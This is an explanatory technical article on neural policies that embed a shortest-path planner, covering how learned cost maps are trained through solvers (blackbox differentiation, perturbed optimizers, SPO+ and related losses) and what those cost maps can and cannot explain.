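# Neural policies with a built-in path planner: what their plans and cost maps explain

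## What is a policy with a planner inside it, and what can be read in it?

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to actions. The agent may be a robot, a car or a video game character, and the observation is often a camera image. In the simplest neural policy, one network takes in the image and outputs the action. A policy with an embedded planner splits the job. A network, here called the cost network, turns the observation into costs on a map. The embedded planner, a fixed, untrained algorithm, then finds the route with the lowest total cost across that map, and the agent takes the first step of the route. The people who build such systems tend to call them interpretable because the costs and the route are explicit objects inside the policy, which an engineer can display on a screen.

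*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-based planners for self-driving cars as an interpretable interface between perception and action. It criticizes the rival design, a network that outputs the car's next positions directly, as difficult for engineers to inspect or repair. Whether planner-based policies are more interpretable depends a good deal on which part of the policy one is trying to read.

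### Graphs, shortest paths and where the costs come from

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with connections, called edges, between some pairs of them. A map divided into square cells can be treated as a graph in which each cell is a node and an edge joins any two cells between which the agent can move. Every edge, or every cell, has a cost, and the cost of a path is the sum of the costs along it. The shortest path problem is to find the path with the lowest cost from a start to a goal. The path is called "shortest" whether the costs stand for distance, time, danger or a mixture.

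Listing all the paths and comparing them is hopeless on a map of any size, as Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, point out. Efficient algorithms exploit the fact that any stretch of a cheapest path is itself a cheapest path between its two ends. Write c(i, j) for the cost of moving from node i to its neighbour j, and C(i) for the cheapest total from i to the goal. Then C is zero at the goal, and everywhere else

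C(i) = the minimum, over all neighbours j, of c(i, j) + C(j).

Dijkstra's algorithm, the best-known method, uses the same fact but works outwards from the start. It keeps a provisional cost for every node reached so far. In each round, it picks the node with the lowest provisional cost, marks that cost as final, and checks whether going through this node lowers the cost of reaching any neighbour. If all costs are positive, no path found later can reach that node at a lower cost. When the algorithm picks the goal, it is therefore guaranteed to have found the best path for the costs it was given.

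Dijkstra (1959) published the method in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, which opens by stipulating that "the length of each branch is given". Kulvicius, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter (2022) note in *Combining Optimal Path Search With Task-Dependent Learning in a Neural Network* that classical planners usually work with costs fixed in advance for all edges. In the policies discussed here, a network instead produces new costs for each observation, and the guarantee covers only the planning done with those costs.

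The network usually learns which costs to produce through imitation learning, in which an expert (a person or a program) demonstrates the task and training adjusts the network until the policy's behaviour matches the expert's. The most direct version, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to map each observation straight to the expert's action. *Learning Spatiotemporal Decision Priors for Efficient Path Planning under Partial Observability* (2026) warns that such policies, used alone, may accumulate errors or lose robustness in unfamiliar environments.

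A policy with a planner inside it can be trained on the same demonstrations as one without, but training compares the planner's path with the expert's path and passes the error back to the cost network. The neuro-algorithmic policy in *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) is trained this way on video games. The training data doesn't include correct costs. The network is corrected only when the path is wrong, so it can learn any costs that produce the right path.

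A cost network can also be trained on examples whose cost maps are known, as in *Path Planning using Instruction-Guided Probabilistic Roadmaps* (2025). Its inputs are a map of obstacles and an instruction in ordinary language. It receives neither start nor goal, so one cost map can be used for many journeys. The designers of this network decided before training what a cost should mean, whereas the meaning has to be worked out afterwards when a network is trained only on an expert's paths.

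### A grid small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a cost network has turned some image into these nine numbers:

```
1  2  1
1  5  1
1  1  1
```

The agent is in the top left cell and the goal is in the bottom right. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the cost of a path is the sum of its cells' costs, including the start and goal cells.

Twelve routes connect the two corners without visiting a cell twice. Going down the left side and then right along the bottom has a total cost of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Going right along the top and then down has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. The other ten routes pass through the centre, and each has a total cost of at least 9.

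Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path without the list. It starts with 1 for the top left cell, which gives the cell below it a provisional 2 and the cell to its right a provisional 3. It settles the cell with 2 first, which gives the bottom left cell 3 and the centre 7. A few rounds later the goal receives 5 through the bottom middle cell, while the centre is still unsettled at 7. The plan is down, down, right, right, so the action is "down".

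If the bottom middle cell rises from 1 to 3 and the other cells stay the same, the lower route costs 7 and the upper route still costs 6, so the plan switches to the upper route. The action changes to "right", even though the changed cell is three moves away from the agent.

A network that output actions directly would also have switched from "down" to "right", but an observer would have seen only those two outputs. With the planner, an observer can identify the cell responsible and calculate how large a change in its cost was needed. The two routes share their first and last cells, so they differ only in the three cells between, which originally cost 1 + 1 + 1 on the lower route and 2 + 1 + 1 on the upper. The routes tie when the bottom middle cell costs 2, and above 2 the upper route has the lower total cost.

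The grid doesn't show why that cell went from 1 to 3. There may be water on it, a moving obstacle may be about to arrive, or a shadow may have fallen across the image when there were no shadows in the training data. The nine numbers would be the same in each case.

### Three questions inside one word

The term "interpretable" is therefore ambiguous. It can refer to at least three questions: what the policy plans to do, what it weighs, and why it assigns the costs it does. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all of them.

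The plan shows what the policy intends, if "intends" means only which route the policy has computed. This is an advantage over explanations constructed afterwards, because the policy takes its action from the displayed plan itself. However, policies of this kind often replan at every step and carry out only the first move. In that case, the rest of the displayed route is a forecast of what the agent would do if the costs came out the same when it replanned.

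The cost map shows what the policy weighs. Its numbers are the ones the planner used, so anyone can add them up to check that the plan follows, but they don't establish why a cell has a high or low cost. Vlastelica and colleagues remark in a footnote about their neuro-algorithmic policy that the network need not learn the exact costs, because only the best paths matter. In the grid above, the centre could cost 50 instead of 5 and neither plan would change. A high cost means that the planner will accept some extra cost elsewhere to avoid the cell, other things equal. Further evidence is needed to show that the cell is dangerous. Vlastelica and colleagues offer some from one of their games, where they found the predicted costs "highly interpretable" because these matched the future movements of obstacles. But that is an observation about what one network learned, which the architecture did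 not guarantee.

Visible costs are useful even to someone who does not understand them. The driving planner of Abouelazm and colleagues scores a set of sampled trajectories instead of searching a graph, but it has the same exposed layer of costs, and its designers use that layer for repairs. Let C be the predicted cost of a trajectory at some moment, C_max the highest cost the model can assign, and E a penalty between 0 and 1 from an outside source, such as traffic-light data sent to the car. The repaired cost is

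(1 − E) · C + E · C_max.

When E is 1, the cost goes to its maximum whatever the network predicted. This works without retraining the network or knowing how it computed C.

The design does not show why the costs are what they are. The same driving planner, for example, computes the cost of a candidate trajectory at a given moment by adding three learned vectors, one for the position and time, one for the car's present surroundings, and one for a hypothesis about how the traffic will develop. A small network then maps the sum to a number between a fixed minimum and maximum. The training objective pushes costs up for trajectories that collide, leave the road or stray from the expert's, but a reader cannot tell from a high cost which of these considerations produced it, or whether any did.

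In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue for judging interpretability separately for the inputs, the models of the world and of preferences, and the decision-making in reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards). They also borrow two stricter notions. A model is simulatable if a person can reproduce its inner working, and decomposable if a person can intuitively understand each of its parts. Dijkstra's algorithm is clearly simulatable on nine cells. Reproducing it on nine hundred is tedious, but a person can still check the chosen path against an alternative.

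Decomposability is the difficult criterion for these policies to meet. The definition Glanois and colleagues use requires intelligible inputs, so it excludes a simple model running on complex, highly engineered features. A shortest-path algorithm running on the output of a deep network looks very much like such a model. A cost does seem easier to grasp than an arbitrary feature, because it has a fixed and known role in the decision, with higher costs leading to more avoidance. But this only describes how the planner uses the number. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes components that are readable by design from those that become readable through a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the first. The plan and the cost map are available by design, but interpreting the cost network requires an external method.

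### From inverse shortest paths to solver layers

The idea of inferring costs from routes is older than deep learning. When Burton and Toint wrote *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (1992), they knew of no earlier method designed for the task. They motivated it with road traffic. Traffic planners estimate what each road costs a driver, but drivers often perceive different costs. If the planners know some of the routes drivers take, they can adjust their estimates just enough to make those routes the shortest. Burton and Toint's other example was seismology. Earthquake waves take the fastest path through rock, so their arrival times at the surface give information about transmission times below.

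An observed path shows only that its total cost is no higher than that of any alternative between the same two points. If a walker goes down and then right on the grid above, the three cells on that side have a total cost no higher than the three on the other side, and no higher than any route through the centre. These inequalities don't determine the cost of any single cell, so Burton and Toint needed the prior estimate to choose one of many possible answers.

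From about 2000, research on inverse reinforcement learning took up a more general version of the problem, inferring the rewards or costs behind demonstrated behaviour. Zimmermann and Frejinger single out a 2006 method by Ratliff and colleagues for teaching robots to plan paths. It described the ground by features such as elevation, slope and vegetation, and learned a weight for each so that the demonstrated path would beat every other path by a margin. These weights could be used to explain, at least roughly, why a cell had a high cost, for example because it was steep and steepness had a large weight. Later designs replaced the named features with a deep network working on raw images, which greatly widened their scope but made this kind of explanation unavailable.

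Researchers still needed a way to train such a network together with the planner. By 2016 they had built differentiable approximations of planning algorithms into networks, and other optimisation procedures followed. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) showed in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* how to use an unmodified combinatorial algorithm, such as Dijkstra's, as a network layer. Training through this layer requires a substitute gradient, because a small change in the costs usually leaves the best path unchanged. They tested the method on terrain images from the game Warcraft II, with the shortest path as the only label. On unseen maps of 12 by 12 cells, 96 per cent of the predicted paths had the optimal cost, compared with 23 per cent for a standard image network without the solver, which had fitted its training maps perfectly. In 2021, the neuro-algorithmic policy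 put this kind of solver layer inside an agent.

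## How is a network trained through a shortest-path solver?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the training program runs the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) and calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights increased slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a policy with an embedded planner, the weights determine the costs, the costs determine the path, and the path determines the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the rates of change at these three stages. The rate from costs to path is almost always zero, so the gradient is almost always zero too, and training leaves the weights unchanged.

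### Why the true gradient is no use

On the three-by-three grid in the previous section, raising the cost of the bottom middle cell has no effect on the plan until the cost passes 2. The plan then changes abruptly and stays the same as the cost rises further.

The general case needs some notation. Let w be the list of costs. Let y be a path, in the form of a list with a 1 for every cell or edge that the path uses and a 0 for every other. The inner product w · y multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the total cost of the path. If Y is the set of valid paths from start to goal, the solver computes

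y(w) = arg min over y in Y of w · y,

where "arg min" means the path that has the lowest cost, as opposed to the lowest cost itself. Y contains finitely many paths, so y(w) can only stay the same or jump. Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms*, describe the space of all possible cost lists as a set of cones, one for each path that can come out cheapest. (They are cones because multiplying every cost by the same positive number never changes the best path.) Inside a cone the derivative is zero. On the boundaries, where paths tie, there is no derivative.

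Vlastelica and colleagues stress that the gradient exists almost everywhere but is unhelpful. Rolínek, Musil and colleagues (2019) applied the same technique to ranking images in *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation*. They call the task an interpolation problem rather than a gradient estimation problem. Estimating the true gradient more accurately would not help, because it is zero wherever it exists.

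One common response is to smooth the solver, so that its output changes gradually from one solution to the next instead of jumping, but some wrong predictions can still produce no usable gradient. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single decision between 0 and 1. The true cost is 4 per unit, so the right decision is 0, but a negative predicted cost leads to the decision 1. With a smoothing strength of 6, predictions between −6 and 0 produce a usable gradient, while a prediction of −10 still leads to the decision 1 and produces no gradient. In the paper's simulations of larger problems, where the solver had to pick the best of up to 100 items, the gradient of the regret was zero whenever the smoothing strength was below 1.

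Another response is to train without gradients. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) notes that tree-based and search-based methods avoid the problem, but a cost network that works on camera images is usually a deep network, which needs gradients. A third idea is to change each cost in turn by a noticeable amount and re-solve after each change. On a map of 30 by 30 cells, this takes 900 extra solves per training example, and most of them would return the same path.

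### Solving the problem twice

Blackbox differentiation, the method by which Vlastelica and colleagues trained a network around an unmodified solver, needs one extra solve. The training program goes through five steps:

1. Run the solver on the network's costs w, and store w and the resulting path ŷ.
2. Compute the loss L of that path, and its gradient dL/dy with respect to the entries of the path.
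3. Form the modified costs w′ = w + λ · dL/dy, where λ is a positive number chosen in advance.
4. Run the same solver on w′, which gives a second path, y_λ.
5. Return (y_λ − ŷ)/λ in place of the true gradient with respect to w, and let ordinary training carry it back into the network.

An entry of dL/dy is positive if using that edge increases the loss and negative if using it reduces the loss. The modified costs are therefore higher than the originals on harmful edges and lower on helpful ones, and y_λ is the lowest-cost path under the modified costs. Step 5 returns zero for edges that both paths or neither path uses. For an edge that only the first path uses, it returns a negative number, and gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient, raises the cost of that edge. Descent lowers the cost of an edge that only the second path uses. The thesis *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms*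 (2022) describes the method as a finite difference, a slope computed from two separate points, taken in one step along the incoming gradient.

The neuro-algorithmic policy of Vlastelica and colleagues learns its costs from the Hamming loss, the number of entries in which the planned path and the expert's path differ. If y* is the expert's path, the loss is the sum over all entries of

y(1 − y*) + (1 − y)y*.

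Its slope is 1 for every edge the expert did not use and −1 for every edge the expert used. Step 3 therefore adds λ to the cost of each edge off the expert's path and subtracts λ from the cost of each edge on it.

In the smallest example, two edges each lead directly from start to goal. The network gives them the costs (3, 5), so the planner takes the first edge and ŷ = (1, 0). The expert took the second, so y* = (0, 1). The Hamming loss is 2, because both entries are wrong, and dL/dy = (1, −1).

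With λ = 0.5, the modified costs are (3.5, 4.5). The first route still has the lower cost, so the second solve returns the same path as the first and the gradient is zero, even though the plan is wrong. With λ = 4, the modified costs are (7, 1), so the second solve returns (0, 1) and the gradient is ((0, 1) − (1, 0))/4 = (−1/4, 1/4). Descent then raises the first cost and lowers the second, as it should. The result of the second solve changes at λ = 1, where the modified costs are both 4.

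### The loss that this gradient belongs to

The substitute gradient is the exact gradient of a specific function rather than just a rule of thumb, and Vlastelica and colleagues prove several of that function's properties.

They first replace the loss L by its linear approximation f around the path ŷ. (The Hamming loss in the form above is already linear, so nothing changes.) The path y_λ from the second solve is the one that minimises w · y + λ f(y), the cost of the path plus λ times its loss. Because f is linear, adding λ f(y) to the objective has the same effect as changing the costs to w′, and that is why one more call to the same solver is enough. The interpolated loss is then

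f_λ(w) = f(y_λ) − (1/λ) · [w · y(w) − w · y_λ].

f_λ is the lowest value of "cost plus λ times loss" minus the lowest value of "cost" alone, divided by λ. The difference measures how much the lowest total rises when each path is penalized for its errors. As edge costs change, the lowest-cost path can switch abruptly, but the lowest total changes continuously because the two paths have equal totals at the switch. Only the slope of the total changes abruptly there. Slightly raising an edge's cost raises the lowest total by the same amount if the edge is on the lowest-cost path, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The gradient of the lowest total is therefore the path itself, and the gradient of f_λ is (y_λ − ŷ)/λ.

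For the two routes, let d be the cost of the expert's route minus the cost of the other. The Hamming loss of the planner's choice jumps from 0 when d is negative to 2 when d is positive. The interpolated loss replaces this jump with a gradual rise. It is 0 up to d = 0, equals d/λ between d = 0 and d = 2λ, and stays at 2 beyond that.

The theorem establishes three properties of f_λ. It is continuous and piecewise linear, so its gradient exists nearly everywhere. The region where it differs from the original loss grows with λ and vanishes as λ goes to zero. For the two routes, this region is the interval from 0 to 2λ. Within the region, f_λ consists of finitely many ramps, each leading from the loss of one path to the loss of another, though some may be incomplete. With many competing paths, a ramp may reach a loss value away from the costs at which the original loss has that value, but only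 by at most a constant times λ.

These guarantees require a solver that finds the true minimum of a linear objective, as Dijkstra's algorithm does for a shortest path with non-negative costs. They describe the shape of the function minimized in training. They do not guarantee that training will find the right paths or learn the right costs.

### Choosing λ

The costs (3, 5) correspond to d = 2. The table gives the result for three values of λ, and the true loss is 2 in every row.

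| λ | Modified costs | Second path | Gradient | Interpolated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3.5, 4.5) | first route | (0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | second route | (−1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| 4 | (7, 1) | second route | (−1/4, 1/4) | 1/2 |

At λ = 0.5, the interpolated loss matches the true loss exactly but gives no direction for changing the costs. At λ = 4, it gives the right direction, but its value is only a quarter of the true loss. On a map with many routes, a large enough λ under the Hamming loss also makes the surcharges outweigh the network's own costs, so the second solve returns the expert's path whatever those costs were. With a smaller λ, it may return a path between the network's original path and the expert's, which corrects part of the mistake at little extra cost.

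Vlastelica and colleagues trace their method to loss-augmented inference. They note that other researchers had proposed the same update in a different context from 2010 onwards, before the theorem, but had recommended it only with λ going to zero. In a solver layer, that limit gives the true gradient, which is zero and therefore useless for training. Vlastelica and colleagues instead suggest a λ that brings the two terms of w′ to the same order of magnitude, roughly the average cost divided by the average size of the entries in dL/dy. For the two routes this is 4/1 = 4. They found that the exact choice was not critical, and they used values between 10 and 20 in their experiments.

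The software library *PyEPO* (2022), which includes blackbox differentiation as a ready-made layer, repeats the recommended range of 10 to 20 for λ. A fixed range is risky, though, because the right λ depends on the scale of the costs. If the network output the same two costs as (300, 500), a λ of 20 would change them to (320, 480) and produce no gradient. Only a λ above 100 would produce one.

Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, found that a closely related method, which adds random noise to the costs, is especially sensitive to λ. Very small values gave gradients that were almost always zero, and large values gave biased ones. They therefore set the size of the change from w to w′ as a fraction of the size of w, and adjust this fraction during training. They raise it when the gradient has, on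 average, no more than about one non-zero entry per example, and lower it otherwise. This need not contradict the more relaxed view of Vlastelica and colleagues. Under the Hamming loss, every entry of dL/dy is 1 or −1, so only the scale of the costs can drift during training. Minervini and colleagues used losses computed by further network layers, whose gradients can also change in size.

Dijkstra's algorithm requires non-negative costs, but the modified costs can be negative. With λ = 6, for example, the modified costs of the two routes would be (9, −1). An implementation has to either set negative costs to zero, which departs somewhat from the formula in the theorem, or use another algorithm for the second solve.

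### Where learning stops

Suppose training changes the two costs directly, subtracting 1.2 times the gradient at each step. (In a real policy, the step changes the network's weights, which changes the costs.) With λ = 4, the costs go from (3, 5) to (3.3, 4.7), then (3.6, 4.4), (3.9, 4.1) and (4.2, 3.8). The planner now takes the expert's route. The surcharges would only favour that route further, so the second solve returns it again, the gradient is zero, and learning stops with the expert's route costing 0.4 less than the other.

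If the true costs are (9, 1), the expert's route is cheaper by 8, but the learned costs differ by only a twentieth of that. If the true costs were (4.1, 4.0), training would have gone through the same four steps and ended on the same two numbers, because it uses only the expert's choice, which is the same in both cases. Training with the Hamming loss therefore determines which route is cheaper but not by how much.

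A loss that uses the true costs, where they are known, does not fix this by itself. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) still includes blackbox differentiation among its benchmark methods, and trains it on the regret. For true costs of (9, 1), the regret of the first route is 9 − 1 = 8, and dL/dy is (9, 1). Even λ = 0.5 then changes the predicted costs from (3, 5) to (7.5, 5.5), so the solver picks the second route and the network receives a correction. But the regret, too, is zero as soon as the second route is ahead by any amount, so learning stops within one step of that point.

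Mandi and colleagues describe the same stopping point for a different loss. In their example, the task is to choose the higher-valued of two items, whose true values are 5 and 10. Predictions of 8 and 8.01 already give the right choice, so the gradient, which is the right solution minus the predicted one, is zero. Blackbox differentiation returns the same difference, divided by λ, whenever its second solve finds the expert's path. Mandi and colleagues contrast the first loss with SPO+, which keeps widening the predicted gap until it is at least half the true gap, here 2.5, but requires the true values.

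Stopping so early also makes the plan fragile. Suppose the costs of two routes are (4.2, 3.8). If the network misestimates each by 0.25 on a new image, in the wrong directions, the costs become (3.95, 4.05) and the plan is wrong. With a gap of 8, the same errors would not change the plan. Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge that training does not push the costs in their neuro-algorithmic policy to be robust to small errors, so they add a margin during training. All costs can also shrink together towards zero, where every cone meets and a tiny error can produce any path. Sahoo and colleagues observed this collapse under blackbox differentiation in a tour-planning task, after they added noise to the gradients and switched off the random noise on the costs that had served as a margin.

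On a map with more than two edges, the loss also leaves open which part of a route was at fault. Return to the nine cells of the previous section, where the planner goes down the left side and along the bottom for a total of 5. Suppose there is water on the bottom middle cell, its true cost is 3 rather than 1, and the expert therefore takes the upper route. With λ = 0.5, the second solve returns the upper route. The gradient is −2 on each of the three cells that only the lower route uses, 2 on each of the three that only the upper route uses, and 0 on the centre and the two shared corners. If each step subtracts 0.05 times the gradient, two steps are enough to change the plan, and the costs are then

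```
1    1.8  0.8
1.2  5    0.8
1.2  1.2  1
```

The upper route now has a total cost of 5.4 and the lower one 5.6, so the planner chooses the upper route, which matches the expert's exactly. The cell with water on it has the same cost, 1.2, as the two dry cells before it.

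## What other differentiable solver layers are there?

Blackbox differentiation needs two solves per training example and a well-chosen λ, and it stops correcting the costs once the plan matches the expert's. Other methods differ in how many solves they need, whether they need the true costs, and how far they separate the costs before they stop. The stopping point matters most for interpreting the cost map because it determines what the size of a cost can mean.

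The two-route example from the previous section is enough to compare these layers. The network assigns the routes costs of (3, 5), so the planner takes the first, but the expert took the second. Some methods also need the true costs, which are (9, 1). The lead of the expert's route is the other route's cost minus its own. The true lead is 8, and the lead under the network's initial costs is −2.

### Averaging over random noise

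Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the costs before each solve and average the resulting paths:

ȳ(w) = the average of y(w + σZ) over random draws of Z,

where Z is a list of random numbers, one for each cost, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Each solve still returns a single path, but the probability of getting that path changes gradually with the costs. The average is therefore differentiable and never locally constant. The method works with existing solvers, and a larger σ makes the average smoother.

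Suppose the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 on the difference between the two routes. The planner then picks the first route in 84 per cent of draws, and the average path is (0.84, 0.16). If the first cost rises from 3 to 3.5, the planner still picks the first route when there is no noise, but that route's share of the draws falls to 77 per cent, and training can use that change. An agent cannot drive a mixture of two routes, so the average is useful only in training. The finished policy can plan without noise.

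Berthet and colleagues connect this average to a family of losses from structured prediction, the Fenchel-Young losses. Up to a constant, the loss for an expert's path y* is the cost of that path minus the average lowest total under noise:

w · y* − the average of min over y of (w + σZ) · y.

Its gradient is y* − ȳ(w), which here is (−0.84, 0.84), so gradient descent raises the first cost and lowers the second. Training requires only the expert's path and one solve per noise sample.

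This loss keeps changing the costs after the plan becomes right. At a lead of 0.4, where blackbox differentiation stopped in the previous section, the planner picks the expert's route in only 58 per cent of the draws, so the gradient is still (−0.42, 0.42). At a lead of 4 the share is about 98 per cent, so the gradient is small. The final lead therefore depends on σ and the length of training, and it would be the same if the true costs were (4.1, 4.0).

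The costs hold more information if experts disagree. If 70 per cent of them take the second route in the same situation, the corrections cancel out when that route wins 70 per cent of the draws, which happens at a lead of about 1.05. The lead then measures how consistently experts prefer the route, which is related to its true advantage but not the same.

### Treating the solver as a negative identity

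Sahoo and colleagues leave out the second solve altogether. Their training program runs the solver once, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the path, and passes back

−dL/dy

as the gradient with respect to the costs. This amounts to assuming that the use of each edge falls by one unit when its cost rises by one unit. If the loss is the sum of absolute differences between the two paths, then dL/dy is (1, −1) in the example and the cost network receives (−1, 1), the right direction. There is no λ to choose.

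The assumption is false for any real solver, but it works because the identity gradient is proportional to the blackbox gradient, at the smallest λ that gives a non-zero result, when −dL/dy points from the current path straight to a neighbouring one. Sahoo and colleagues also prove that small enough steps will eventually reach a path with a lower linearized loss, if one exists.

The form of the loss matters more with the identity method than with blackbox differentiation. The absolute difference between the planner's path and the expert's has zero slope on every edge where they agree, so learning stops when the paths match. The neuro-algorithmic policy's Hamming loss equals the absolute difference for every actual path, but its slope depends only on the expert's path. With the identity method, it would produce the same update whatever route the planner returned, so the planner would have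 no influence on training. The costs on and off the expert's path would also keep moving apart after the plan was right.

Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number never changes the plan. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't either, if every candidate solution has the same number of entries equal to 1. Gradient components in these directions are useless, but they still change the network's weights and can outweigh the useful components. Sahoo and colleagues divide the costs by their length ‖w‖ before the solve and, when adding a constant has no effect, also subtract their mean. Backpropagation through these operations removes the useless components.

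In an image search task, where the solver ranks images, this projection raised the share of searches with a relevant image in first place from 13.9 to 60.2 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for blackbox differentiation. In a task of matching points between two photographs, dividing by the length reduced accuracy from 77.2 to 72.6 per cent, because the loss already pointed towards a valid solution and the projection had nothing useful to remove. Imitating an expert's path is more like the matching task than the search task. On Warcraft maps of 32 by 32 cells, the total path cost was about 1.0 per cent above the minimum with the identity method and about 0.9 per cent above it with blackbox differentiation, and normalization made little difference.

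The main gain is therefore shorter training time, and its size depends on the solver. Training on ten-city tours, a hard problem, took 53 minutes instead of 85, while tasks that were easy to solve showed no difference. Dijkstra's algorithm is fast, so a path planner has less to gain. Normalization also scales every cost map to the same overall length, so a cost of 0.1 on one image can't be compared directly with a cost of 0.1 on another.

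### Learning from the true costs

Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed SPO+ (from "smart predict-then-optimize") for cases where the training data include the true costs. The regret has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so they replaced it with a convex function that is never smaller. Write c for the true costs and y* for the best path under them. The loss is

max over y of (c − 2w) · y + 2w · y* − c · y*,

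and its subgradient, which replaces the gradient where the function has a kink, is 2(y* − y(2w − c)). In the example, 2w − c is (−3, 9), so the solver returns the first route and the cost network receives (−2, 2). The loss is 12, compared with a regret of 8.

As the previous section noted, SPO+ widens the predicted lead until it is at least half the true lead. That minimum is 4 here and would be 0.05 for true costs of (4.1, 4.0). SPO+ therefore preserves some information about how much better the right route is, which imitating the path alone does not. However, it does not reduce a lead that is too large.

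If the true costs are available, the network can learn to predict them by regression, minimizing the squared error on every edge. However, this also penalizes the many errors that don't affect the decision. *Decision-Focused Learning* gives the example of a packing problem, where overestimating the value of an item that belongs in the solution adds to the prediction error without changing the decision, while a small error elsewhere may change it. A model that can't predict everything accurately should be most accurate where errors would change the decision.

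That argument weakens as the model becomes more flexible. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, cite earlier theoretical work showing that regression reaches low regret faster when the model class can represent the true expected costs. For a deep cost network with known true costs, regression may be the better choice, especially if people will read the map, because it trains the network to match the true cost in every cell.

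For models that can't represent the true costs, Gupta and Huang offer a loss of their own. Let V(w) be the lowest total under the costs w. The true cost of the chosen plan is the rate at which V changes when w moves in the direction c, and they estimate this rate with a small backward step:

[V(w) − V(w − hc)]/h,

where h is the step size. A forward step, with V(w + hc) − V(w), gives the interpolated loss of blackbox differentiation. The forward version never exceeds the true cost of the plan, so it is optimistic, and the backward version never falls below it.

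On the two routes, the forward version corrects the costs while the plan is wrong and stops once the plan is right. The backward version has a zero gradient while the plan is wrong, then widens the lead of a correct plan until it reaches h times the true lead. A central difference, which Gupta and Huang also define, corrects the costs when the plan is wrong and widens the lead when it is right. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the backward version's regret approaches the best the model class can achieve as the training set grows, even if no model in the class is correct. However, the backward version's loss is non-convex and can be hard to minimize.

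### When the planner receives negative costs

SPO+ runs the planner on the costs 2w − c, which can be negative even if w and c are both positive, like the first cost in the example, −3. Adding random noise can also make small costs negative. Dijkstra's algorithm, which needs non-negative costs, can then return the wrong path. If the agent can move back and forth over a cell with a negative cost, the path's total cost falls with every visit, so there is no best plan.

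Mandi, Höller and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, ran into this problem when they applied SPO+ to automated planning, where a program searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They tested it on finding routes on a grid, delivering packages by truck (Transport) and collecting data with Mars rovers (Rovers). A linear model predicted the cost of each action from five numbers.

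They first tried setting the model's negative outputs to zero. On a grid of 5 by 5 nodes, with a solver that accepts negative costs, this raised the regret from 8.3 to 10.9 per cent of the best route's cost. The effect may be smaller with a deep network. Sahoo and colleagues used a smooth function that keeps all costs positive, and their Warcraft paths were still within about 1 per cent of the best. But positive predictions don't solve the training problem, since 2w − c can still be negative.

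Mandi and colleagues therefore compared ways of repairing the costs just before each call to the planner. Thresholding replaces every negative cost with zero. Add-min finds the lowest cost and, if it is negative, adds its absolute value to all costs. A third method, which can be combined with either repair, adds a penalty to the loss so that training discourages negative costs. The penalty is the sum over all actions of max(c − 2w, 0). The table gives the regret, as a percentage of the optimal plan's cost, for three of their nine problems.

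| Training method | 10 by 10 grid | Transport, two packages | Rovers, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the true costs | 12.6 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| SPO+ with thresholding | 39.8 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| SPO+ with add-min | 9.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| SPO+ with thresholding and penalty | 9.2 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| SPO+ with add-min and penalty | 9.4 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

Thresholding alone did worse than regression on all nine problems, because it erases the differences between negative costs. With the penalty, SPO+ beat regression on all nine, and the choice between thresholding and add-min made little difference.

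Add-min alone did well on the grids but lost to regression on four of the seven other problems. Differences in plan length may explain this. On these grids the agent moves only up or right, so every route has the same number of steps, and adding a constant to the cost of each step doesn't change which route is cheapest. In the other problems it can, because plans can differ in length. Suppose one plan has a single action that costs 3, and another has two actions that cost −2 and 4, for a total of 2. Add-min raises every action's cost by 2, which brings the first plan to 5 and the second to 6, so the planner wrongly picks the first. The same error can occur with a robot that can move in all four directions, because its routes also differ in length.

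The penalty also changes what the costs mean, because it raises any predicted cost that is less than half the true cost, even for actions that no good plan would use. SPO+ alone sets no such minimum on individual costs.

### Training without a solver

Solving planning problems repeatedly took up most of the training time in these experiments. On a Transport problem with three packages, 20 passes through the data took 4,800 seconds. Mandi and colleagues reduced this to 1,050 seconds by solving only 20 per cent of the cases and choosing the best stored plan for the rest. Regret rose from 4.2 to 4.7 per cent, still below the 5.8 per cent for regression.

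Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, remove the solver from training completely. Their loss, LAVA, compares the expert's solution y* only with its neighbours, the adjacent corners of the set of feasible solutions:

the sum over all neighbours y′ of max(w · y* − w · y′, −ε).

On a grid with one-way moves, a route's neighbours are the routes that leave it once and rejoin it once. Any other route combines several such detours. If no single detour lowers the total cost, no combination does, so a route with a lower cost than all its neighbours has the lowest cost of any route.

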